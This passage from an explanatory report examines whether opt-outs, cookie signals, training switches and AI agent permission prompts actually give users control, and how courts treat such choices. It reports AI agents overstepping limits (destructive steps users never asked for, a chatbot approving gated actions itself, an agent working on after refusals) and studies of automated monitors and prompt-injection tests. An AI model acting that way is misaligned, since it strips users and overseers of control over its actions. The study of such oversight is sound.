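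In their replies, Google and Meta both expect the website to act on the signal and then tell them, even though the browser sends them the signal directly. A website owner, in turn, may assume that its banner supplier or the advertising company handles the signal, and it makes no difference to the user which of them was responsible.

The signal does have some effect. Rasaii and colleagues found that turning it on cut the old cookies reaching trackers by about 30%, and that refusing the banners as well removed another 32% on later visits. Enforcement could increase these reductions, but it has been light so far. California fined Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 and Disney $2.75 million in February 2026 for ignoring the signal. PPC Land reports an estimate that the websites in the audit could owe $5.8 billion in total, more than a thousand times the two fines combined.

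### What changed across whole markets

Tests of single websites cannot show whether companies ended up with less data overall. Economists have studied this by treating the start of the GDPR in May 2018 as a natural experiment and comparing Europeans with people elsewhere.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, analytics and similar services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the GDPR's effect lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

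Consent requests did not explain the increase in concentration, according to the researchers. The websites changed their suppliers themselves, probably because they feared fines, and returned to their earlier practices when few fines came. This is better evidence that legal risk affects companies than that users' choices do.

*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), by Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz, studies consumers' privacy choices using data from a company that tracked customers for much of the online travel industry. After the GDPR, the number of consumers the company could observe fell by 12.5%, so refusing did reduce the data it received. But the company could follow the remaining consumers for longer than before, and each was worth more to advertisers on average.

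The proposed explanation is that some privacy-conscious people had previously protected themselves by deleting cookies. Suppose one of ten customers deletes her cookies after every visit and visits five times. The company's data then shows fourteen people, nine with full histories and five who each appear once and never buy again. If she refuses tracking instead, those five disappear from the data, and the company can predict all nine remaining customers better.

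Refusing protects the person who refuses, and may do so better than deleting cookies did. It also makes everyone else's data more useful to the company, which recovered part of its lost advertising revenue. The study covers one intermediary in one industry, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere.

### When the phone enforces the refusal

Unlike a banner, Apple's App Tracking Transparency does not rely on the company that wants the data. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Since April 2021, apps have had to ask permission before reading it. If the user refuses, the operating system gives the app a row of zeros instead. The code never leaves the phone's system software, so the developer cannot get it by ignoring the refusal or installing the prompt wrongly.

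Apple's prompt had consequences that no cookie banner has had. In February 2022 Meta told investors that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. One reason for the difference is that more than half of users refuse Apple's prompt. Another is that a refusal reliably removes something the advertiser needs.

Some tracking continued by other means. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. Apps could no longer read the identifier without permission, but they contained about as many tracking tools as before, and many still sent out details that could help identify a phone. The study found nine apps that used code from a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, to work out a shared identifier on its servers. Apple's rules forbid this, but the operating system does not prevent it. The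 prompt therefore reliably controls access to the identifier, but otherwise depends on developers following the rules.

Apple's tracking prompt also doesn't cover what a company learns inside its own apps. Meta may still use what people do on Instagram to choose the advertisements they see there, and Apple may use its own data in the same way. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it introduced the prompt, which put smaller publishers at a disadvantage. As with the GDPR, restricting data sharing between companies favoured those that already had a lot of data.

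### Why nobody outside can run this test on a training switch

Apple's prompt doesn't cover chatbot conversations, because users give them directly to the company that wants to use them. An operating system could hide a user's name from the provider, but it can't withhold her question and still get an answer. Training then happens on the provider's servers. A researcher who turns off the training switch can watch the browser send the new setting to the provider, but can't see which stored chats go into the next model.

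A researcher could use the model to test indirectly whether the provider honours a refusal. She could type invented sentences, each containing a made-up name and number, into some accounts with training on and others with training off. When the provider releases a new model, she would ask it to complete the sentences. If it completes one from an account with training off, the setting did not keep that sentence out of training. If it completes none of them, she has learned very little, because models rarely memorise something they have seen only once.

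Researchers also have statistical methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a particular text. Michael Duan and colleagues tested them in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that in most settings they did barely better than guessing. The tests used models with public training data, and an outsider testing a commercial chatbot would have less information.

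Most of the evidence therefore comes from regulators and courts, which can demand internal documents. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but had kept them. It had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models it had built with them.

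In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over Alexa, its voice assistant. The FTC alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's recordings, it kept written transcripts, and that such data was valuable for teaching Alexa to understand children. Amazon denied breaking the law. The case concerns people who told a company to stop using their data for a product that learns from it, though it did not involve a chatbot's training switch.

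Court cases can also clear a company. In January 2025 a user sued LinkedIn, alleging that it had let others use customers' private messages to train AI. He dropped the case within days, after LinkedIn showed his lawyers evidence that it had not used the messages to train AI. The lawyers said so publicly, but other users had to take their word for it. Other cases reach a verdict. In Rodriguez v. Google, a jury considered data that Google had collected from people who had turned off a tracking setting.

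These cases can't give a failure rate like the 65.4% for cookies, because regulators and lawyers investigate where they already suspect something. There are reasons to expect chatbot providers to honor refusals more often than websites do. Refusals on the web often fail because the website, its banner supplier and the advertising company each control only part of the process, whereas a chatbot provider controls the opt-out switch, the stored chats and the training. The provider also has little to gain from cheating. If 7–14% of users opt out, their chats would add only modestly to the data it already has. A regulator that found out could also order it to delete the model.

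Providers are more likely to violate a user's choice by mistake than on purpose, because the setting has to take effect in every system that holds a copy of a chat. The FTC's case against Amazon concerned a leftover copy.

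## Does approving an AI agent's actions put the user in control?

A permission prompt is easier to judge than a training switch, because the user can see that an action she refuses does not happen. But the prompt gives her control only if she can tell from it what she is approving and keeps reading the prompts when there are many.

### How an agent asks for permission

The model inside an agent proposes a command, a line of text that tells the computer to run a test or delete a file, for example. The surrounding program then runs the command, blocks it or asks the user. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads files freely but asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the internet, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

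Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to fix a failing test. The agent asks to run the test, then to edit a file, then to run the test again. Each time, she can approve the action, refuse it, or approve it and create an "always allow" rule so the program stops asking about similar actions. She can also write rules herself, including ones that always block a command. A single task can trigger dozens of prompts, so many people look for ways to see fewer of them.

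| Arrangement | What the user decides | What the agent does without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Each action as it comes up | Reads files |
| "Always allow" rule | A kind of command, once | Anything that matches the rule |
| Plan approval | A written proposal, before the work starts | Reads and explores until the user approves |
| Automated check | Whether to use this mode | Whatever a second model does not block |
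| No checks | Whether to use this mode | Almost everything |
| Closed working environment | What the agent can reach | Most things inside the boundary |

People often combine approval prompts with technical limits on what an agent can do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes what its coding agent Codex can technically do from when it must ask for approval. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder, has no network access, and asks before going beyond either limit. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a similar boundary for Claude Code as a way to reduce constant prompting.

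The operating system enforces such a boundary, so it holds even when the model misunderstands what the user wanted. An instruction typed into the chat, such as "don't touch this folder", works only if the model follows it. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source agent projects and concluded that whether a limit holds depends on whether code or only a written instruction enforces it. But a boundary does not protect the files inside it, which are usually the ones the user is working on.

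### What happened when Anthropic planted dangerous commands

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic said one reason for the change was that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

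A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading the requests. Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of it. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

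Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate did not change with session length.

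In this experiment, the automated check blocked 800 commands that people approved. People blocked 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding human review to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic ran this study in support of its own product change, which also benefits its business: it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A developer with her own database at stake would probably look harder. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain because each tester saw only one planted command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who got through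 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, only a very large bias could account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

The check's score depends on the planted commands being clearly dangerous, and real cases are harder. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions from its employees' sessions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the check let through about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

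In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it might take a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission for a destructive step that the user never mentioned. The automated check therefore still has to infer what the user agreed to from what she typed, and it sometimes infers too much. Anthropic conceded that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the automated check was "arguably a regression".

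Outside firms also tested the check as part of Anthropic's preparations. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted attacks in records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But even with all checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the check's effectiveness.

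Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting records from a live database.

The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how often harm occurs in each mode overall. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm per session would be the same in both. People also choose their mode, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where mistakes do more damage.

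### What people do instead of reading

Without an automated check, an agent's commands often run with no review at all. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic's usage figures, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had either used the mode without checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had also written overly permissive rules.

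Users describe themselves as more careful than this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Most (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges.

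These figures are hard to reconcile with the planted commands, most of which got through even though they were the kind of request that people say they check. The practitioners were volunteers reporting on their own behavior, and some may have described what they do when they are being careful. A third of them admitted that they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee said that three hours before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything."

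Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, but "don't ask again" does exactly that. If a developer clicks it to get a prompt out of her way, the program still treats the click as a considered decision about every similar command to come.

### What the prompt leaves out

Even a careful user can approve a harmful action, because the prompt shows the command and not its effects. A short, routine-looking command may run a script that the prompt does not display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of weaknesses that would let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions go through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information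 to judge the action.

The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the surrounding program's safeguards to 218. A report can count in all three groups, so these numbers are not shares of the blame, but the user is the least common factor. People who post about lost files are not a random sample of users, so the study can't show how often such losses happen. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the reports of actual damage or demonstrated attacks involved files or secrets that nobody could fully recover.

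Refusing an action doesn't always put the user in control either. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several of Codex's requests while looking for a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limit he had tried to set. Agents are designed to try another approach when one is blocked, and users often want that. But when a user refuses one command, the agent can't tell whether she objects to the method or to the whole idea, and the approval prompt rarely lets her say which.

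An AI agent may act without asking the user, even when its settings require approval. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. In one case it created an email draft and, when asked, said it had inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by cutting off the tool entirely.

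Michael and Roesner write that such designs create the appearance of control while reducing actual control. They worked from outside the companies, so they could not see how often this happened, and the products have changed since. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Users now at least have a notice that a model is deciding for them.

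### Do rules written by the user work better?

People who tire of prompts could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, while the other 7 went beyond the user's requests, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

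Participants in one group decided whether to approve each action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant, including all 7 that the participant had not requested. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

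| | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| Model reviews first | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide at a prompt, where they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. Yet they felt about as much in control as the other groups.

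Yan had to recruit extra people for the rule-writing group to balance the numbers, so the assignment was not fully random. The gap with the model-review group was also no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Participants accepted some unrequested actions, and nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

The group that approved every action refused 60% of the unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands. But Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and there were only 18. More than a third of the actions were worth questioning, and participants had nothing else to do. Human review seems to work tolerably when requests are few, readable and often doubtful, but in coding they are usually numerous, hard to read and rarely doubtful.

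### The case for asking a person

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must stay involved in decisions because only the user knows what she wants. Her request is rarely precise enough for a model to check every action against it, and only she knows some of the missing facts. A model that checks another model may also be vulnerable to the same attack. As further support, they report that of 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and none relied on a model alone.

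Anthropic's change of default in August only partly weakened the argument from practice, because auto mode still applies the user's own rules and returns to manual approval when the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The argument from missing information is stronger. No check can determine that a folder holds the only copy of someone's wedding photos if she never mentioned them. A prompt helps only if it shows her that the agent is about to delete that folder.

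Approving plans may be a better use of the user's attention than approving single actions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, 13 times the rate for single actions. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before the agent has changed anything, and one decision covers many steps. The user can also judge whether the approach makes sense, which is hard to do from a list of separate commands.

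The 39% rejection rate does not measure how many dangerous plans people catch. The refusal option is labelled "No, keep planning", so many rejections are probably requests for a revision, and people who ask for a plan may be more careful to begin with. Nobody has published a test of whether people catch flaws planted in plans, like the one that used planted commands. Approving a plan also doesn't bind the agent to follow each step. On the approval screen, the option Anthropic lists first approves the plan and starts auto mode, which hands the checking of the agent's steps to a model.

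Users can also review an agent's work at the end, if they can still undo it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage itself in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still awaiting the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Undoing changes can't make a leaked password secret again, so the system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files.

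### Who does the work of prevention?

Under manual approval, the provider builds an agent that may do something destructive and gives the user the job of stopping it. An automated check moves much of that job back to the provider. Anthropic now runs the check by default and has stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing. This constrains the provider more than approval prompts did, because the product behaves differently even if the user does nothing.

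Handing the work of approving an agent's actions to an automated check does not necessarily transfer legal responsibility. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that nobody should treat OpenAI's reviewer as a guarantee of security. These warnings are accurate, since any such check will miss some cases, but they also notify users that the remaining risk is theirs to manage.

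Claude Code's permission prompt has meanwhile given way to a choice of mode, and users have to opt out of the new default. Anthropic notified consumers in the product, but kept the old default for Enterprise customers at first and promised to email their administrators before changing it. People who had already set another default could keep it, and Claude Code shows them only one prompt to switch. But its prompts for shell commands (text commands that operate the computer) now include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so someone clicking through them quickly can switch modes while trying to approve one command.

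Whether the user or an automated check approves an action, the provider can point to something the user did. If a developer approves a destructive command in Manual mode, her approval is on record, even though 86% of the testers approved one too. She could then become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system she had little control over. If the automated check lets the same command through, she never approved it herself, and the provider can cite only the mode she was using and what she typed when she set the task.

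## Who is legally responsible after the click?

A provider can cite the command a developer approved or the setting she chose, but it must still persuade a court that her choice matters. Some judges have accepted a warning or an objection form as a reason to rule for the company. But in a case about a Google privacy setting, a jury treated the users' choice as an instruction that Google had wrongly ignored.

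### What users agree to

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat from the position of an EU consumer. They included only the 21 documents that the companies make part of the contract, as they stood in November 2025. Two people separately answered 59 questions about each service. Their answers differed in 86 places, mostly because one had missed something, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled each difference.

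None of the six companies promises that its service will be accurate, stable or fit for any particular purpose. All six make users solely responsible for their inputs and the chatbot's outputs, and none accepts liability for those outputs. Users can lose their accounts if their inputs or outputs break the rules. The companies give 30 days' notice of new terms, but they can change the service without notice. Mistral also forbids its "customer" to report a serious incident to the authorities unless AI law requires it, and does not make clear whether "customer" includes ordinary consumers.

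Making users responsible for inputs is defensible, because they decide what to type. Outputs also depend on a model that the company trained and on hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation. A user who gets a bad answer can only reword her question. She has more control over how she uses the answer, and if she publishes a false accusation that a chatbot invented, it is fair to hold her partly responsible. But the terms do not distinguish between generating an output and using it.

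An earlier study by Lilian Edwards, Igor Szpotakowski and colleagues, *Private Ordering, Generative AI and the 'Platformisation Paradigm'* (2025), compared the terms of 13 providers. According to Pandit and colleagues, it found that the companies unconditionally assigned users the risk of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content. Edwards and her colleagues argued that AI companies were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like a website that hosts other people's posts. That comparison is weak because a website host does not write the posts. The researchers also doubted that competition would lead to fairer terms. The six later contracts support that doubt, since companies from the US, France and China all put the same responsibility on users.

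### Which clauses can a court strike out?

Contract clauses are not always enforceable. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a consumer is not bound by a standard term that, contrary to good faith, creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. The directive also lists terms that may be unfair as a guide for judges, who still have to assess each clause.

| What the company's terms provide | Matching entry on the EU list | What a judge would have to decide |
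|---|---|---|
| No assurance of quality or accuracy | Limiting the consumer's rights when the company performs badly | What quality the consumer could expect in the first place |
| The service can change without notice | Changing a product's characteristics without a valid reason | Whether improvement or security is a valid reason |
| No standard for judging the service | Letting the company alone decide whether it has kept to the contract | Whether the absence of a standard has that effect |
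| Only Chinese law applies (DeepSeek) | Excluding the consumer's legal rights | Very little, in the researchers' view |

The clause that makes users solely responsible for outputs does not match any entry that Pandit and colleagues cite, so anyone challenging it would have to rely on the general test of good faith and imbalance. The researchers think the clause fails that test because companies can control the model and users can't. Their argument is reasonable, but it comes from academics reading contracts, who did not examine the companies' advertising or help pages, which could help either side.

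In the US, a clear contract clause can decide a case. In Rabin v. Google, a class action over Google Apps, a federal court in California ruled for Google without a trial. According to *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026), published by Google's law firm, Cooley, the court held that Google's conduct could not be "unfair" under the state's competition law when the contracts expressly authorised it. The plaintiff also could not sue over Google's alleged misrepresentations, because he had not shown that he relied on anything Google said outside the contract. The case did not involve AI, but the reasoning would suit any provider whose terms spell out what it does with users' data.

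### A warning that defeated someone who never saw it

Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, but a warning can affect others too. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI over a conversation he was not part of. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT generated a false summary in which the group accused Walters of embezzling its money. Riehl found that this was untrue and did not publish it.

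In May 2025 a state judge in Gwinnett County ruled for OpenAI without a trial. One of her reasons was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had displayed a message that it could not open the link he gave it, and OpenAI warned users in its terms and on the screen that answers might be wrong. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT gave made-up answers.

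This reasoning follows from defamation law, in which a false statement harms someone's reputation through what its readers believe. A warning therefore reduces the harm if it stops readers from believing the statement. Walters did not have to agree to anything for the warning to count against him.

The ruling gives providers only limited protection. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had no damages to recover because the only reader had not believed the claim. He would probably have lost even without the warnings. Someone dismissed because her employer believed an invented accusation would have a much stronger case, even if the employer had been shown the same warnings. The decision also does not bind other judges, because it came from a trial court.

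### An objection form that helped to justify training

In the spring of 2025 Meta told its European users that from 27 May it would train AI models on the public posts of adults on Facebook and Instagram. Users could prevent this by filling in an objection form or by making their posts private. A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May.

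Meta relied on its legitimate interests, not on consent. To use that ground, a company must have a lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. The judges accepted that Meta had a lawful aim and that no less intrusive method would work as well. In weighing the interests, they noted that the posts were already public and that Meta removed details such as full names and email addresses from the data. They also gave weight to Meta having told users in advance and to users being able to refuse.

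The objection form therefore limited Meta by letting some people keep their posts out of the training data, but it also helped Meta justify training on everyone else's posts. The number of people who used the form made little difference to this justification, because Meta could interpret a low number of objections as a sign that few people minded. The evidence on chatbots suggests that many people may instead not have known they could object, since only 14–29% of users in the British surveys knew that they could opt out of training.

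The argument is weakest for people who appear in someone else's post. A woman whose brother writes publicly about her illness may not have a Facebook account or know that his post could end up in a model. EU law gives health data special protection, but the judges held that in this setting it protects such third parties only once they ask for their data to be removed, which leaves prevention to people who have had no notice.

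The court decided the case after a summary examination, as is usual in urgent proceedings, and its decision could not be appealed. The decision does not settle the question for other courts or for a full trial.

European lawmakers are considering whether to strengthen the right to object. Under the GDPR, a person who objects to a use based on legitimate interests must currently give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds to continue. Only objections to direct marketing are unconditional. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal pairs the new provision on AI and legitimate interests with an unconditional right to object. The proposed right is not yet in force because the Parliament still has to settle its position.

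An unconditional right to object would constrain companies by removing their power to reject objections. Training would still go ahead by default until a person objected, so people who did not know about it would be in the same position as before. Judges might even give an absolute right more weight than Meta's form when they balance the interests, which would make it easier to justify using the data of people who did not object.

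### Terms of use as a defence after a death

Before OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025 at the age of 16. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death and attributed it at least partly to his "misuse" of the product.

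OpenAI cited terms that require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, prohibit anyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safety measures, and have users accept that they rely on its answers at their own risk. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer objected that the company was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT as it was designed to work.

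Contract law gives OpenAI only limited help. Minors in California can cancel most contracts they make, Adam's parents had not agreed to the terms on his behalf, and some safety duties apply regardless of what a customer signs. The terms may help OpenAI more as evidence that it did not intend this use. But misuse generally excuses a manufacturer in California only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot is easy to foresee.

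A company's answer to a complaint usually lists every defence it might need, so OpenAI's answer shows what it is prepared to argue, not what a court will accept. A jury might react to the argument differently from a judge, and researchers have tested similar arguments on mock jurors.

State governments can avoid the dispute over terms, because an attorney general suing a company has not agreed to any. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. These claims depend on what OpenAI told the public, so a court would have to weigh a warning in the terms against the company's more reassuring statements elsewhere. OpenAI replied that it has strong protections for younger users and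 wants to work with the states.

A legislature can also decide in advance who bears the blame. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decision systems divides fault between the developer, which makes a system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. When an employer rejects an applicant with the help of a purchased AI tool, neither the employer nor the seller can shift all the blame to the other. The applicant usually hasn't agreed to anything and has no control over the tool, so it makes sense to divide the fault between the two businesses.

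A rule for dividing fault between businesses is less helpful for consumer chatbots. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both develop and run their chatbots, so there is no second company to share the fault, and the rule does not determine how much of it falls on the user.

### The Google setting that led to a $425.7 million verdict

Google accounts have a setting called Web & App Activity. Google described a supplementary setting as covering Chrome history and "activities from sites, apps, and devices that use Google services". A person who read this would probably expect switching off the supplementary setting to stop Google from recording what she did in other companies' apps.

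Google kept receiving that information because many developers build their apps with Google's Firebase or advertising code, which reports app activity to Google. The *Frequently Asked Questions* on the official Google Web & App Activity Lawsuit site lists Uber, Venmo and TikTok among the plaintiffs' examples. When users had the setting off, Google stored the reports without linking them to their accounts. It used them, for example, to show advertisers whether an advert had led someone to install an app.

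Anibal Rodriguez and other users sued Google in 2020. They argued at first that choosing the privacy setting had formed a contract with Google, and that Google had broken it. *Court Grants Dismissal of Wiretapping and Contract Claims* (Inside Class Actions, 2022) reports that the court dismissed this claim. Although clicking "accept" can bind a user to a provider's terms, turning off a switch that Google offered did not bind Google by contract. The users had to rely on privacy claims under California law, which depend on what people could reasonably expect and whether the company's conduct was highly offensive.

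Google's main defence was that these users had consented. Its lawyers argued that it had clearly disclosed that it would keep collecting anonymised data to give app developers statistics. Anyone who switched the setting off saw a screen headed "Are You Sure?" with a link to information about the data Google still collected. Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* (2025) reports that one of the lawyers told the jury there had been no leak, misuse or sale of data. By this argument, the setting did its job by keeping the activity out of the user's account and out of personalisation.

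In January 2025, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to decide the case for Google before trial (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). According to Courthouse News, he found it unclear whether a reasonable user would have thought she was consenting, and pointed to messages in which Google's own employees had called the switch confusing. An appeals court had applied the same test in a similar case about Chrome, asking what a reasonable user would understand from the disclosures, regardless of how a lawyer might read them.

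The jury saw more of this internal evidence, including a Google-commissioned survey in which participants expected the switch to stop the company from saving their activity. One employee had written that Google's wording gave users a "false sense of security" and was "very deceptive", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026).

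On 3 September 2025 the jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and for intrusion upon seclusion (prying into someone's private affairs). It awarded $425.7 million to a class of about 98 million users, or roughly $4 each. It rejected the consent defence but cleared Google of breaking California's computer-access law and awarded no punitive damages. The foreperson said the jurors had imagined themselves as an average user, who is "probably a skimmer", and thought the consent wording should have been more obvious (Bloomberg Government's *Google's Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms* (2025)).

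Google's warning differed from the one that helped OpenAI against Walters. Riehl had received warnings about ChatGPT's limits in the conversation itself, and he already distrusted it. Google put the important information behind a link on a screen that people saw just after they had said no.

After the verdict, Google also tried to use Apple's tracking prompt to break up the class. It suggested that iPhone users who had allowed an app to track them had shown consent, and that those who had refused might still have consented to the collection of anonymised data if they took "tracking" to mean only collecting data that identified them. Seeborg rejected both arguments. If he had accepted them, either answer to Apple's prompt could have counted as consent to Google's data collection.

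### Why the collection could continue

The users also asked for an order requiring Google to stop collecting the data, delete what it had and destroy any models or services built with it. Seeborg refused on 30 January 2026. He reasoned that collecting the data was not illegal in itself, and that Google had broken the law by misleading people about it. Google had since rewritten its settings page, which now warns users that Google can still collect and use data not linked to their account, whatever settings they choose.

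The users objected that "can" still sounded as if they might have some control. Seeborg answered that Google might or might not collect the data, but "either way, the user has no say". He considered Google unlikely to return to the old wording, because it had already lost more than $400 million over that wording and the change had cost almost nothing.

The verdict corrected Google's description of the setting but did not stop the collection, so a user who turns the setting off today can expect Google to go on collecting the same kind of data. The new notice tells her about this, which makes a future claim harder because this one depended on users misunderstanding the setting. The court's approach is consistent, since a judge can't ban a practice merely because a company once described it wrongly. But a privacy setting adds little when the law does not restrict the underlying collection.

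Seeborg also refused to order Google to delete the old data. He accepted that nothing prevents Google from continuing to profit from it, but thought the damages already covered that. By contrast, an earlier class action about Chrome's Incognito mode, which Google settled in 2024, led to the deletion of data and changes to internal policy but paid users nothing, according to Bloomberg Government. The settlement achieved more for people whose main concern is what happens to their data.

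In the same motion, the users asked for $2.36 billion, their estimate of Google's profits from the data. Seeborg refused, partly because they already had a legal remedy in damages. They had asked the jury for about $31 billion and failed to persuade it, and he did not want to give them a second attempt.

He also found the estimate unreliable. The users' expert attributed 55% of the revenue to measuring app installations, which was the share advertisers spent on adverts that led people to install an app. But advertisers had spent that money before anyone measured the results. Google earned money from the data only to the extent that good results persuaded advertisers to spend more later, and about 80% of advertisers also used outside companies to measure results.

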